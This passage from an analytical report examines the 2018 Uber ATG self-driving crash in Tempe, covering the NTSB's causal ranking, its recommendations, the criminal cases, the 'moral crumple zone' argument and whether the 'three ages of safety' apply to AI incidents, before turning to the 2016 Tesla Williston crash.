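Most of these changes addressed the weak checking. The clearest example is the camera system, which meant that checks no longer depended on a colleague's complaint or a supervisor's free time. The right to request a halt would have given someone like Miller a formal way to give his warning, though the NTSB does not say how ATG would have handled such a request.

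It is harder to know whether attitudes changed. Business Insider later interviewed ten current and former employees, some of whom worried that ATG had not fixed the internal problems behind its earlier practices. They said employees thought promotions were political and suspected that the conference rooms were bugged, which Uber denied. In a leaked staff survey, employees felt good about the safety of the cars, but many said they were stressed. These accounts are compatible, since a company can improve its procedures and still be an unpleasant place to work. But people who distrust their managers may hesitate to report a concern.

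### The six recommendations and what became of them

The NTSB issued six recommendations in November 2019:

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments continually, including how developers monitor their drivers |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive drivers |
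| Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Inform the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both of the measures proposed for Arizona |
| ATG | Complete its SMS, covering all four parts |

NHTSA declined to act on either of the NTSB's two recommendations to it. NHTSA (2020) wrote in a letter of March 6, 2020, that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety. It considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest way to advance transparency and safety, and did not think a requirement would be appropriate "at this time." It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

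The argument is somewhat persuasive against the second recommendation. A regulator that approves or rejects safety plans without agreed criteria may do so arbitrarily, and its approval could give the public false confidence. The NTSB itself recognized that it would be difficult to set a standard for what an automated driving system must detect.

The argument is much weaker against the first recommendation. NHTSA could have required every developer to submit a report without grading any of them, and comparable reports would have helped it develop the criteria it lacked. A regulator can also easily judge some parts of a safety plan without a consensus on software, such as whether a company has a safety manager, how many people are in each car and how often someone reviews the driver video. In 2018, ATG would have done poorly on all three.

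ATG told the NTSB in May 2019 that its SMS would take four or five years to complete, which meant 2024 at the latest. In December 2020, before ATG had time to carry out the recommendation addressed to it, Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. So the NTSB's judgment that the plan "begins to address" ATG's deficiencies was never tested while ATG belonged to Uber.

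Arizona and the federal government have since added rules, but not of the kind the NTSB proposed. In 2021, Arizona's legislature wrote provisions similar to the 2018 order into state law, and NHTSA began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports give NHTSA information it did not collect systematically in 2018, but companies have to file them only after a crash. The NTSB wanted someone to examine a company's safety plan before its first test drive. Arizona and NHTSA may have revised their rules since 2021.

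## Which cause counts as the cause

The NTSB put Vasquez's inattention first in its statement of probable cause and ATG's management after it. Philosophers, lawyers and safety researchers have since analyzed the same facts, and several disagree with that order or have misreported it.

### The NTSB's ranking

The NTSB placed the causes on three levels:

- *Probable cause:* Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal cell phone distracted her visually throughout the trip.

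- *Contributing factors at ATG:* inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing their automation complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture."

- *Further contributing factors:* the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

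This list does not name the software's mistakes, the restricted brakes or the deactivated Volvo system. It covers them only indirectly, through ATG's procedures for assessing risk. It also omits NHTSA, although two of the six recommendations went to the agency and Landsberg wrote that the board had "chastised" it.

Of the agency's 19 findings, however, 11 concern ATG's system, staffing or management, and only two concern Vasquez's attention. Three concern government rules for testing, and one concerns Herzberg. The remaining two rule out other factors, such as fatigue and a slow emergency response.

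The NTSB does not explain why it ranked the causes as it did. The order is consistent with how close each cause was to the impact, since Vasquez was the last person who could have stopped the car. But the NTSB also found that ATG's safety culture contributed to her long distraction, so by the agency's own account, the company helped bring about the probable cause.

This may be why some papers reverse the NTSB's ranking of the causes. Raji and Dobbe (2024) write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that the NTSB declared ATG's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. Singh and Singh (2025) write in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* that the agency found safety culture to be the "most likely cause" and "also blamed" the safety driver.

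The mistake does little to weaken Raji and Dobbe's argument. They point out that test cars are in effect prototypes on public roads and that people should expect them to fail, so the safeguards around them matter more than any particular engineering failure. The NTSB's findings support this, although its statement of probable cause doesn't rank the causes that way.

### The but-for test

Lawyers often start with the but-for test, under which a fault is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Applying the test to the Tempe crash means imagining the same night with only one thing changed.

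| Change | Would it have prevented the crash? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive safety driver | Likely | Good: observations at the site and measured braking, though nobody knows how soon a person supervising the car would have stepped in |
| Volvo's AEB on | Probably; if not, a much slower impact | Fair: Volvo's own simulation and an independent track test, both without ATG's radars |
| Better tracking | Probably, if the software had then predicted the crossing in time | Fair for ATG's later software as a whole, from its own simulation; none for tracking alone |
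| Freer braking by ATG's software | Only with full braking at once; otherwise a slower impact | Weak: simple calculations |
| Second person in the car | Possibly | Weak: expert judgment |
| Live gaze alarm | Probably, if it sounded within about three seconds | Weak: the timing of Vasquez's glances, but no test |

The simulation and the track test show what Volvo's AEB could do in an ordinary XC90. But if ATG had left Volvo's system on in March 2018, it could have interfered with ATG's own system. A fair comparison therefore has to assume that ATG had already done the engineering work it did after the crash.

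The NTSB does not conclude that a second person in the car would have prevented the crash, and nobody knows where that person would have been looking in the last few seconds. Claims about this are sometimes too confident. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), for example, cites several reports as implying that two people would have avoided the crash, with one watching the road and the other keeping up with Slack, a workplace messaging service.

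Whether the gaze alarm would have prevented the crash largely depends on how long it lets the driver look away. ATG's later camera system sounds a chime after "several seconds," and Vasquez's final glance away from the road began six seconds before impact. With a three-second limit, the chime would have sounded three seconds before impact. If she had braked fully one second later, the car would have been about 38 meters from Herzberg and would have needed about 21 meters to stop. With a five-second limit, the chime would have sounded just as she looked up anyway.

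The alarm would probably have helped more earlier in the drive. With a three-second limit, it would have sounded about seven times in the three minutes before the crash, and someone interrupted that often would probably not have kept watching a show for long.

### Why one change could be enough when no one fault was

The table can look contradictory. If attention alone would have prevented the crash, her inattention seems to explain it completely, and yet the same reasoning applies to Volvo's AEB. The answer is that the crash needed several conditions at once:

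- P: a pedestrian is in the car's path.

- S: the software does not predict this in time.

- B: no emergency braking system stops the car.

- D: the safety driver does not intervene in time.

Roughly, the crash happens only if P, S, B and D are all true. Making any one of them false prevents it, although none of them is enough to cause it alone.

ATG's record supports this. Its safety drivers routinely met jaywalkers, and Volvo's AEB was off whenever the computer drove. Yet in the 37 earlier crashes and incidents the NTSB lists, no test car hit a pedestrian. ATG's car was the striking vehicle in only two of them. In one it hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane, and in the other a safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Earlier on the evening of the Tempe crash, Vasquez had looked away for much longer on the same stretch of road without crashing.

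The crash was still not a freak coincidence. Vasquez looked down so often that if the software had failed to react to a pedestrian at a random moment of that drive, there was about a one in three chance that nobody was watching the road. ATG had also ensured in advance that condition B would hold in any emergency that its limited braking could not resolve.

The but-for test has some well-known weaknesses, and the Tempe crash illustrates three of them.

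The but-for test counts a fault as a cause only if the crash would not have happened without it, so it can miss two faults that did harm together. By the earlier calculations, the car would still have hit Herzberg if ATG had removed only the one-second wait or only the limits on braking, so neither counts as a cause under the test. If ATG had removed both, full braking might just have stopped the car in time.

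The test also favors causes that are easy to picture. It is easy to imagine Vasquez looking up, but no one can say what difference "a better safety culture" would have made without first specifying a change, such as having a manager watch the driver videos. The same is true of better oversight by Arizona. Organizational causes therefore tend to look weaker than they are.

Every condition that the crash needed is a cause in the sense that the crash would not have happened without it. That includes Herzberg's decision to cross and ATG's decision to test in Tempe, and this sense of "cause" does not rank them. Calling one of them *the* cause requires a further reason, such as who broke a rule, who could have prevented the crash most easily, or whose behavior is most likely to cause the next one. A prosecutor may care most about who broke a rule, but an agency that exists to prevent accidents,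 such as the NTSB, has more reason to care about the next crash. The NTSB sent all its recommendations to organizations.

### The pedestrian, the brick path and the lights

Herzberg's part in the crash fits none of the three ages of safety. A Federal Aviation Administration laboratory tested her blood at the NTSB's request and found no alcohol but 2.126 micrograms per milliliter of methamphetamine. The NTSB says this level strongly indicates impairment and chronic misuse, and Landsberg put it at about ten times a therapeutic dose.

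Herzberg could have seen the car and its headlights from 350 feet away. The video shows her looking over her right shoulder toward the car about one second before impact, roughly when Vasquez looked up. Investigators could not determine whether she had failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed, or expected it to brake for her.

In one finding, the NTSB wrote that the pedestrian's unsafe crossing was "possibly due to" diminished perception and judgment from drug use, but in its statement of probable cause it called her impaired without qualification. Both may be right, because an impaired person can still cross for the same reasons as a sober one, such as misjudging traffic or expecting drivers to slow down.

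Arizona law required Herzberg to yield to vehicles outside a crosswalk, and it required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians anywhere on the road. Her crossing passes the but-for test as clearly as Vasquez's inattention does. ATG could not control who crossed the road, but it knew that people did. Landsberg cites an NTSB study in which nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happened in the dark and over 70 percent between intersections. He expected some readers to see his comments on Herzberg as victim-blaming, and answered that everyone has some responsibility for their own safety. That is fair, but the same figures show that a company testing at night could have predicted crossings like hers.

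The brick path in the median is a weaker candidate. Two of the four signs prohibiting crossing stood on the edge nearest the northbound lanes and faced the road, so someone stepping off the median there would have seen their backs. After the crash, the city added signs that people could read from the median.

However, no walkway led to the bricks from the crosswalk at Curry Road, and nobody knows whether the bricks influenced Herzberg's route. In the ten years before the crash, no pedestrian had been killed or injured between the overpass and Curry Road. A count in June 2018 found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists there in 24 hours, and the NTSB thought this was more than usual because of a musical event nearby.

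The case for lighting as a cause is even weaker. The two nearest working streetlights were within 60 feet of the crash site, and the one broken streetlight was 158 feet beyond it. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), a paper on how to build systems so that people can tell who is accountable, nevertheless describes the road as "dimly lit." The NTSB did not include the lights or the bricks in its findings on the crash.

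Herzberg's decision was a human cause, but "human factors" usually refers to the people who operate the equipment. The median and streetlights were part of a public road, and their designers had no part in ATG's test. Classifying causes only by technology, operator and company leaves out other road users and the design of the road.

### What other methods of analysis bring out

Macrae's sociotechnical analysis in *Risk Analysis* treated the software, the people and the organization as one system and concentrated on conditions inside ATG. Ryan et al. summarize his main points: pressure to deliver a working product, so much test data that the company was slow to learn from it, limits on the software that put normal performance ahead of safety, and too much reliance on safety drivers to stay alert for long periods. Macrae also described staff who feared for the organization's survival and felt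 discouraged from raising safety concerns.

This approach explains well why sensible people might have accepted a bad arrangement. Its point about data is especially useful because it offers a reason other than indifference for ATG's failure to act on what its cars recorded. The approach is less helpful for deciding how much each condition contributed, since pressure and too much data are also common at technology companies that have not caused a death.

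Ryan et al. were more interested in who was responsible for what. They build their model from statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" and distinguish four kinds of responsibility:

- *Role:* A had the task or duty of doing O.

- *Causal:* A helped to bring O about.

- *Legal:* A may have to pay compensation or face punishment for O.

- *Moral:* A deserves praise or blame for O.

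They first drew a diagram of the tasks each actor had before the crash. In a second diagram, they marked what went wrong with each task, using standard words such as "late," "insufficient" or "missing," and traced how one failure affected the next. For example, the car's collision warning is marked "late," and the late warning leaves the safety driver less time to do her own task.

Their accompanying table shows how unevenly legal responsibility fell. It lists seven findings that someone contributed causally to the crash. Four concern ATG, and the table lists liability for each as "not tested." For the pedestrian and the regulators, it lists "none." Only the safety driver's inattention led to a conviction.

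Some of Ryan et al.'s judgments are debatable. They hold ATG morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, arguing that the company was under heavy pressure and may not have acted voluntarily. Pressure from above may excuse an engineer, but it is a poor excuse for the company, which created at least some of that pressure itself. The model treats ATG as a single actor, so it cannot easily separate an engineer's responsibility from the company's. Public documents don't name the individuals involved.

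*Designing Accountable Systems* uses a smaller causal model whose only agents are Uber, Volvo and the safety driver. In its short history of the case, the police first held Herzberg responsible because she had crossed illegally, and attention then turned to Vasquez. Volvo argued that its own system would have prevented the crash if Uber had not turned it off. The model's small size makes it easier to follow who could have done what, but it leaves out regulators.

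Dobbe sets out a more radical alternative from Nancy Leveson, who rejects the search for a "root cause." She argues that explaining an accident as a chain of events draws attention to technical faults and operator errors while hiding the conditions behind them. In her view, investigators should instead ask which safety constraints were missing or unenforced. Whoever controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, feedback on what is happening, and an accurate model of the process.

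Dobbe does not apply these four conditions to Tempe, but they fit ATG's control of its safety drivers well. The company's goal was for drivers to watch the road, and it could act by retraining or dismissing them. Its cameras could have supplied feedback, but it seldom looked at the recordings, so it did not correct its model of the driver as a dependable backup.

Leveson's approach makes the unwatched video look like a central failure, while the but-for table barely shows it. That makes her approach more useful for preventing crashes. But finding a constraint that nobody enforced does not settle whom a court should punish, so the approach cannot replace an account of responsibility.

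### The criminal cases

Prosecutors considered Uber and Vasquez separately. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office announced that Uber would face no criminal charges. According to Singh and Singh, the office lacked the evidence to prove criminal liability.

The company had settled with Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, without admitting liability. Ryan et al. call the settlement a missed opportunity to test important questions about who is liable when an AI system contributes to an accident. The family had no duty to set a precedent, but the settlement meant that no court examined ATG's conduct at trial.

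The Maricopa County Attorney's Office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Singh and Singh date the charge to August 2019 and say she is awaiting trial, but the news reports they cite for the charge are from September 2020, and another report in their footnotes covers her guilty plea. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment more than five years after the crash, which ended the case.

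Endangerment means exposing another person to a serious risk, so the safety driver's guilty plea does not settle whether she caused Herzberg's death. There was also no trial, so no jury weighed her conduct against the company's.

Criminal law can hold people responsible for harm a machine causes. Singh and Singh describe a model in which someone who creates or programs an AI system, or allows it to operate, can be liable if the harm was a foreseeable result. ATG foresaw jaywalkers, since it trained its drivers to deal with them. But a crime usually requires a guilty mind, and at ATG different people knew about the software, the brakes and the unwatched videos.

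Ryan et al. call this the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult to say who is responsible. The case against Vasquez was much simpler because she was one person with one main duty, and video showed her not doing it. That may help explain why the prosecutions ended so differently, although the prosecutors did not give this as their reason.

### The moral crumple zone

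A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar effect in automated systems, where the nearest human operator absorbs the blame. As Dobbe summarizes her argument, frontline operators take the blame for broader failures they have little or no control over.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, applies the idea to Vasquez, comparing her with the operators at Chernobyl, who took much of the blame for the accident there. It also describes how organizations can shed responsibility by leaving difficult decisions to a "human in the loop" without first asking whether the technology suits the task.

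*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper about moral responsibility in military teams of humans and AI, argues that Vasquez, Uber's test driver, became the "locus of blame" although her employer's expectations of her were unrealistic. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* is more guarded. It says she was perhaps legally liable, but that it is "far from clear" that she had enough support to be morally responsible for the crash.

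This view has considerable merit. ATG, not Vasquez, chose to put only one operator in the car, use a monotonous route and restrict automatic braking. The company also benefited from the arrangement because it could put more cars on the road. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged after the crash.

But the argument works best for an operator who did what she reasonably could, and Vasquez did not. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and when the system alerted her earlier that evening, she had taken over within three seconds. The in-car footage mainly shows that she was looking elsewhere, although *Unsafe at any AUC* says that it revealed gaps in her capacity to control the car.

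The operator was most likely watching a television show, which the research on vigilance excuses less than it would a wandering mind. It would be harsh to blame her for a lapse in attention, since people cannot stay perfectly alert for hours, but she could have left the show off. If she was reading work messages, as her lawyers said, the case against her is weaker and the case against ATG is stronger, because the messages were part of her job.

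The safety driver also owed a duty to Herzberg, who had not agreed to take part in a test. The driver was there to protect people like her. An employer's poor supervision does not cancel that duty, just as a hospital's bad management would not excuse a nurse who ignored a patient's alarm to watch television.

Vasquez's responsibility does not reduce ATG's, however, because two parties can each be fully responsible for the same death if each could have prevented it and had a duty to try. The "moral crumple zone" is therefore more convincing as a criticism of how leniently ATG was treated than as a defense of what Vasquez did. A fairer outcome would have kept some penalty for her and also put the company's decisions before a court.

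## Whether the three ages are stages that follow one another

Software, a safety driver and a company all contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death. This combination fits poorly with a history of safety in which technical, human and organizational causes follow one another. How poorly it fits depends on what the three ages describe. Writers on safety have used the scheme in at least three senses, and not all of them imply that a new technology's first accidents should be technical.

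### Dates and turning points

In 1993 the psychologist James Reason described three overlapping ages in how people dealt with hazards. In the technical age they relied on engineering, and in the human error age they concentrated on operators. In the sociotechnical age they came to see accidents as the result of interactions between technical and human factors.

Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden followed in 1998 with a chapter titled "Management and culture: the third age of safety." Later writers disagree about what to call that age. *Safety management*, a wiki page on safety thinking, names it after safety management, while Derbyshire and Day, in *Are we going through the Age of Integration?*, call it cultural. Either name fits the chapter's title, which mentions both management and culture.

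Erik Hollnagel gives the most detailed dates. His 2010 timeline starts with the Industrial Revolution in 1769, and he dates the start of the age of human factors to 1979. In *Right Flight*, a review of Hollnagel's book *Safety-I and Safety-II*, Darby (2014) lists the accidents that he says ended that age.

| Account | Technical age | Human-factors age | Organizational age | Later age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
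| Reason, 1993 | Before and alongside the next | Research from the 1930s to the 1980s | The most recent in 1993 | None |
| Hollnagel, in Darby | Late 18th century until some years after World War II | From Three Mile Island (1979), for "barely a decade" | After Challenger (1986), Chernobyl (1986) and Tenerife (1977) | None |
| ARPANSA | From the 1750s | From Three Mile Island | After Challenger and Chernobyl | Systems or holistic age, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia (2003) |

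An accident that Hollnagel uses to mark the end of the human-factors age happened before that age began. Two Boeing 747s collided on the ground at Tenerife in March 1977, two years before Three Mile Island, which he uses to mark the beginning. He could reply that people drew the organizational lesson from Tenerife only later, but then the ages would date the lessons rather than the accidents.

Interest in the human side of accidents is also much older than 1979. According to posters on the history of safety science from TU Delft, a Dutch university, US Steel started the Safety First movement in 1906 and treated workers' behavior as the main cause of industrial accidents. Between the world wars, psychologists designed tests to identify "accident-prone" workers, though TU Delft notes that the results correlated poorly with actual accidents. *The third age of human factors* dates the discipline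 from the mid-1940s and divides its history into three ages of its own.

Hollnagel's timeline even has a marker for "industrial accident prevention" in 1931, in the middle of the age of technology. This apparently refers to the book by Herbert Heinrich, an insurance man who came to blame 88 percent of industrial accidents on unsafe acts by workers. In the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Global Concept* (2019), Sidney Dekker says researchers have repeatedly proved that figure false. He adds that Heinrich put more weight on physical safeguards early in his career, so the marker's position makes some sense.

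Dekker's history goes decade by decade and does not fit the three ages well. In the 1940s, human-factors specialists argued that engineers should adapt machines to people's limits, since choosing better people would not solve the problem. Attention during this period moved from the worker to the machine, roughly the reverse of what the scheme suggests. By the 1950s and 1960s, system safety engineers were looking at technical, human and environmental contributors together. According to TU Delft, organizational factors such as management were already gaining attention in the 1970s.

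Some of this conflict may come from mixing the history of workplace safety, which is about injuries to employees, with the history of safety in products and engineered systems such as aircraft. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, complains that Hollnagel confuses these two kinds of safety. Safety First and accident-proneness belong to the first history, and Three Mile Island belongs to the second. Leveson also holds that each industry had its own approach to safety, so no single approach ever prevailed, and that American aerospace and defense engineers have analyzed whole systems since the 1950s.

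Leveson is defending a tradition she helped build, and she criticizes Hollnagel's picture of past practice more than the three ages themselves. If she is right, though, the ages did not occur at the same time in every field, so we can't use their dates to determine which age AI is in.

Other writers have added more ages. Derbyshire and Day credit Glendon and colleagues with an "Age of Integration" in 2006. Borys, Else and Leggett proposed a fifth age in 2009, the "adaptive age," concerned with how people adjust to changing conditions. *Progress towards the prediction of adaptation*, a paper on British air traffic control, counts the adaptive age as the fourth, while *Safety management* lists "cognitive complexity" as the fourth. These writers were probably naming new schools of thought, since accidents can hardly have changed in kind that often in twenty years.

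### Causes, attention or remedies

The ages could describe any of three things:

- *Causes:* which causes dominate accidents. Hollnagel writes that in the first age the "dominant threats to safety" came from technology that was itself clunky and unreliable. ARPANSA likewise says that most accidents of the time came from failing technology.

- *Attention:* which causes investigators look for. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes a focus on individuals and a focus on the system as two ways of viewing the same problem. Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, argues that what people can learn from an accident depends on the models and methods they already have.

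- *Remedies:* which measures still bring gains. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, wrote that more "engineering fixes" could no longer solve the remaining problems of complex technologies, and that the usual remedies of human-factors specialists couldn't either.

If investigators begin to ask about management, reports will list more organizational causes even if the accidents themselves stay the same. *Occupational safety, safety management, culture*, a chapter on the years 1990 to 2010, describes something like this. In those years, researchers published only three new models of how occupational accidents happen, while safety management and culture received a great deal of attention.

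The three senses also make different predictions for a new technology such as automated driving:

| What the ages describe | Prediction for a new technology | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Its first accidents come mainly from the technology | Early accidents with strong human and organizational causes |
| Attention | None about its accidents; investigators apply the methods of their own time | An investigation that ignores the methods of its time |
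| Remedies | Engineering brings most of the early gains, and management measures pay off later | Cheap management measures that would have helped from the start |

Hollnagel writes in *Current state* that the rapid mechanization of work produced new types of accidents, in which active technology broke down or malfunctioned. If each new technology repeats this pattern, automated cars should at first crash mainly because of their sensors, computers and software.

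The prediction about remedies is harder to apply, because automated driving is partly a remedy from the human-factors age. In Hollnagel's account of that age, people came to see operators as the weak link, and the "obvious" answers were to automate their work or to demand strict compliance with rules. ATG did both when it gave the driving to a computer and relied on a rule about phone use to keep the human operator attentive.

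### The argument from Tempe

Someone who thinks that AI incidents do not move through the ages could argue as follows:

1. The Tempe crash had real causes of each kind: technical, human and organizational.

2. They were distinct contributions, not one cause described in three ways.

3. Tempe is typical of AI incidents.

4. If the causes of AI incidents progressed from one kind to the next, the pattern would look different.

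Therefore, AI incidents show all three kinds of cause at once.

The argument extends beyond this one crash only if Tempe is typical, and testing that requires comparing it with other incidents. The Tempe record and the history of the three-ages scheme are enough to test the rest of the argument.

### Whether all three kinds of cause were real

The human cause has the best support, since an attentive safety driver would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The organizational cause is well documented, because ATG's own records show that it removed the second person from the car and seldom reviewed its videos, but it is harder to say how much difference better management would have made.

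Whether the Tempe crash had a technical cause depends on what "technical" means. No part of the car is known to have broken. If the word means equipment failure, as it did for most of the age of technology, the crash had no technical cause and the argument fails at its first step.

Engineers rightly use the word more broadly. Reason cites an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, of 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984. Of the 387 root causes it identified, 33 percent were design deficiencies and only 7 percent were manufacturing deficiencies. ATG's rule of discarding an object's tracking history was a flawed design in this sense, and it would be odd to exclude it because the computer executed it correctly.

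Someone who believes the ages follow one another can accept all this and still doubt that the crash had an organizational cause. They could argue that automated driving was still in its technical age in 2018, but the NTSB investigated the crash using the ideas of the organizational age. The agency compared ATG with the four parts of a safety management system and found gaps, as it might have at almost any company that had grown so fast. On this view, the crash was the kind that happens with immature technology. Hollnagel quotes Hale, Kirwan and Kjellén, who wrote in 2007 that designers cannot reasonably predict some consequences of a technology, particularly a new one, until it has led to accidents.

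This is a serious objection, but the record contains three answers to it:

- Some of the organizational evidence did not come from investigators. Robbie Miller, the ATG manager, complained about driver conduct and asked for a second person in each car five days before the crash.

- ATG did not need an accident to discover jaywalkers. It trained its safety drivers to expect them.

- Immature technology needs more management, not less. A company that knows its software will make mistakes has to decide where to test it, at what speed and with what backup. These decisions matter most while the software is at its worst, so there is no reason to expect organizational causes to wait until it improves.

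The objection does show that the NTSB's methods may have influenced how much weight it gave each cause. But the same point weakens the historical case for a technical age. An inspector who examined a burst boiler in 1850 may never have asked who set the working pressure or how long the stoker had been on duty. If so, he would have blamed the boiler whatever the owner had done. Early accidents in older technologies may look more technical than the Tempe crash partly because investigators didn't record the human and organizational causes.

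### Whether the causes were distinct

ATG's one-second delay in braking was both a technical cause, because it was a rule in the software, and an organizational one, because the company accepted the risk. A single decision can therefore count as two of the three kinds of cause.

Reason's own terms make this easy to do. He calls a decision a latent failure if its damage lies dormant until something else triggers it, and he names designers as a likely source of such failures, alongside managers and regulators. His use of the nuclear data shows how much the choice of headings matters:

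- The Institute attributed 52 percent of the root causes to problems of human performance.

- Reason counts design and manufacturing deficiencies as man-made too, which raises the figure to 92 percent.

- He attributes only about 8 percent to the operators. This matches the share for failure to follow procedures, which was 16 percent of the 52 percent.

So the human share of the same 387 causes is 8, 52 or 92 percent, depending on who counts as the human.

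The best reply is to count each decision once and see whether any heading is empty. If every choice ATG made goes under the organizational heading, including the limits on braking, the deactivated Volvo system and the rule on tracking history, the technical heading still has the software's failure to recognize a woman pushing a bicycle. The NTSB links even that failure to a design that did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, so it is not entirely separate from ATG's choices. Vasquez's long glances away from the road remain a human cause.

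If all the choices about software and brakes count as technical, the organizational causes still include the unwatched videos and the move to one person per car. Each category contains at least one cause under either count, although the stricter count leaves little in the technical category, and even that is open to dispute.

The causes also occurred separately, as we would expect if they were distinct. Vasquez had looked away before, ATG's cars had encountered jaywalkers, and managers had left videos unwatched, all without anyone being killed.

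But distinct causes can still depend on each other. In Reason's model of accidents, poor decisions by senior executives affect line management and then working conditions, which lead to unsafe acts at the front line. ATG's management contributed to the crash in this indirect way. A supervisor's failure to review a video would not have caused a death that night if the software had predicted Herzberg's path and the driver had been watching the road.

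The phrase "all three at once" is a little misleading, because the organizational causes had been in place for months before the software's error and Vasquez's inattention coincided for a few seconds. Those causes made the coincidence more likely.

ARPANSA describes a stronger view from the organizational age, in which human errors and technical failures are the "progeny" of "parent problems" higher up. This view explains only part of the Tempe crash. Better managers could have kept the March 2018 software off a 45 mph road, but supervising staff more closely would not have made it recognize Herzberg. Vasquez also made her own choice, most likely to watch a television show.

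### Whether a progression would look different

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a progression of ages predicts something other than a crash with technical, human and organizational causes. Reason's ages overlapped from the beginning. In ARPANSA's version, each new age expanded the focus of safety management, so the organizational age covered people and technology as well as the organization. A crash in 2018 with all three kinds of cause is consistent with this version.

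This objection is sound against anyone who treats the three ages as entirely separate. But if the ages can mix in any proportion at any time, the scheme predicts nothing about AI or anything else. To describe a progression in causes, it must specify the order in which the proportions change, for example that the technical share falls as a technology matures. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require a series of crashes, with their causes counted under fixed headings.

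The accident that supposedly opened the human-factors age was a mixture too. Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues (2017), in *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha*, summarize what the presidential commission found at Three Mile Island:

- *Technical:* a water pump failed, and radioactive gases escaped through an open safety valve.

- *Human:* poorly trained operators struggled to pick out the important signals among more than 100 alarms.

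- *Organizational:* the plant's safety management was inadequate, and the responsible managers ran several sites from an office hundreds of kilometers away.

ARPANSA quotes the same commission as blaming "people-related problems and not equipment problems." Both summaries can be fair, since "people" may include managers. But someone could have cited this accident in 1979 as the start of an organizational age, seven years before Challenger and Chernobyl. Swuste and colleagues report that the inquiry into Piper Alpha, an oil platform where 167 people died in 1988, found similar shortcomings. A mixture of causes is therefore not unique to AI, and it doesn't show whether a technology is young or old.

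Reason's explanation for such mixtures is that many high-risk technologies have so many safeguards that an accident requires several failures together. He thought accidents in simpler systems would require fewer failures because those systems have fewer safeguards. By this logic, early accidents with a new technology that has few safeguards should have few causes.

The Tempe crash has a long list of causes, more like the list for an established nuclear plant. This is probably because ATG put a new technology into an old one. An ordinary XC90 has a human driver, with automatic emergency braking as a backup. ATG switched off Volvo's emergency braking, restricted the braking of its own system, reduced the driver to a monitor and then removed the second operator. Each removed or weakened defense appears in the analysis as a cause.

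Tempe is a poor test of how technologies begin because, although the driving software was immature, the car, the road and the profession of accident investigation were already well established. A technology without such a background would be a better test, if one exists.

### Where Tempe counts against a progression

If the ages describe what investigators look for, the Tempe crash is consistent with a progression. The NTSB examined the software, the driver and the company in 2019, as we would expect if investigators' attention had widened over time. ARPANSA's holistic age, which emphasizes how these three factors interact, describes the more recent analyses of the crash quite well.

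If the three ages describe which causes dominate, the Tempe crash is evidence against a strict sequence in which organizational causes become important only after the technology is reliable. ATG was three years old and its software still raised false alarms, but its management already mattered. The crash is much weaker evidence for or against the milder claim that technical causes have the *largest* share early on, because there is no neutral way to measure the shares in a single crash, as Reason's nuclear figures show.

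Remedies provide the clearest case against treating the three ages as successive stages. A strict order implies that management measures help only once engineering has delivered most of what it can. At ATG, both could still have helped a great deal. The impact would have been much slower if the software had been freer to brake, and regularly reviewing even a little video would probably have shown Vasquez looking away if she had done so on earlier shifts.

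Reason's own claim about remedies still holds, because he made it about complex technologies that already had elaborate defenses. He did not say that companies with new technologies could postpone managing risk until their engineers had finished.

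## Whether other AI incidents show the same mixture

To check whether Tempe is typical of AI incidents, one can ask what failed technically in other incidents, what people on the front line did, what their organizations had decided beforehand, and who investigated and what access they had.

In this comparison, a human cause is something that a person operating, supervising or advising the system did or failed to do during the event. An organizational cause is a company's earlier choice about design, staffing or deployment, and a technical cause is a fault or limit in how the system performed. Engineers' and executives' earlier choices count as organizational because, if they counted as human, every incident would have a human cause by definition.

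### The Tesla crash at Williston

Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016, when his Tesla Model S drove at 74 mph under a semitrailer that was turning left across the highway. Tesla's Autopilot was steering the car and controlling its speed, but it is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so Brown was responsible for watching the road. Most details of the crash come from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

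Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and the system did not identify this one. The car gave no collision warning, and its automatic emergency braking did not activate. The NTSB found no mechanical failure in either vehicle. As in Tempe, the equipment worked as designed, but the design did not cover a hazard that was easy to foresee. The NTSB cites figures showing that 36 percent of all crashes happen at intersections.

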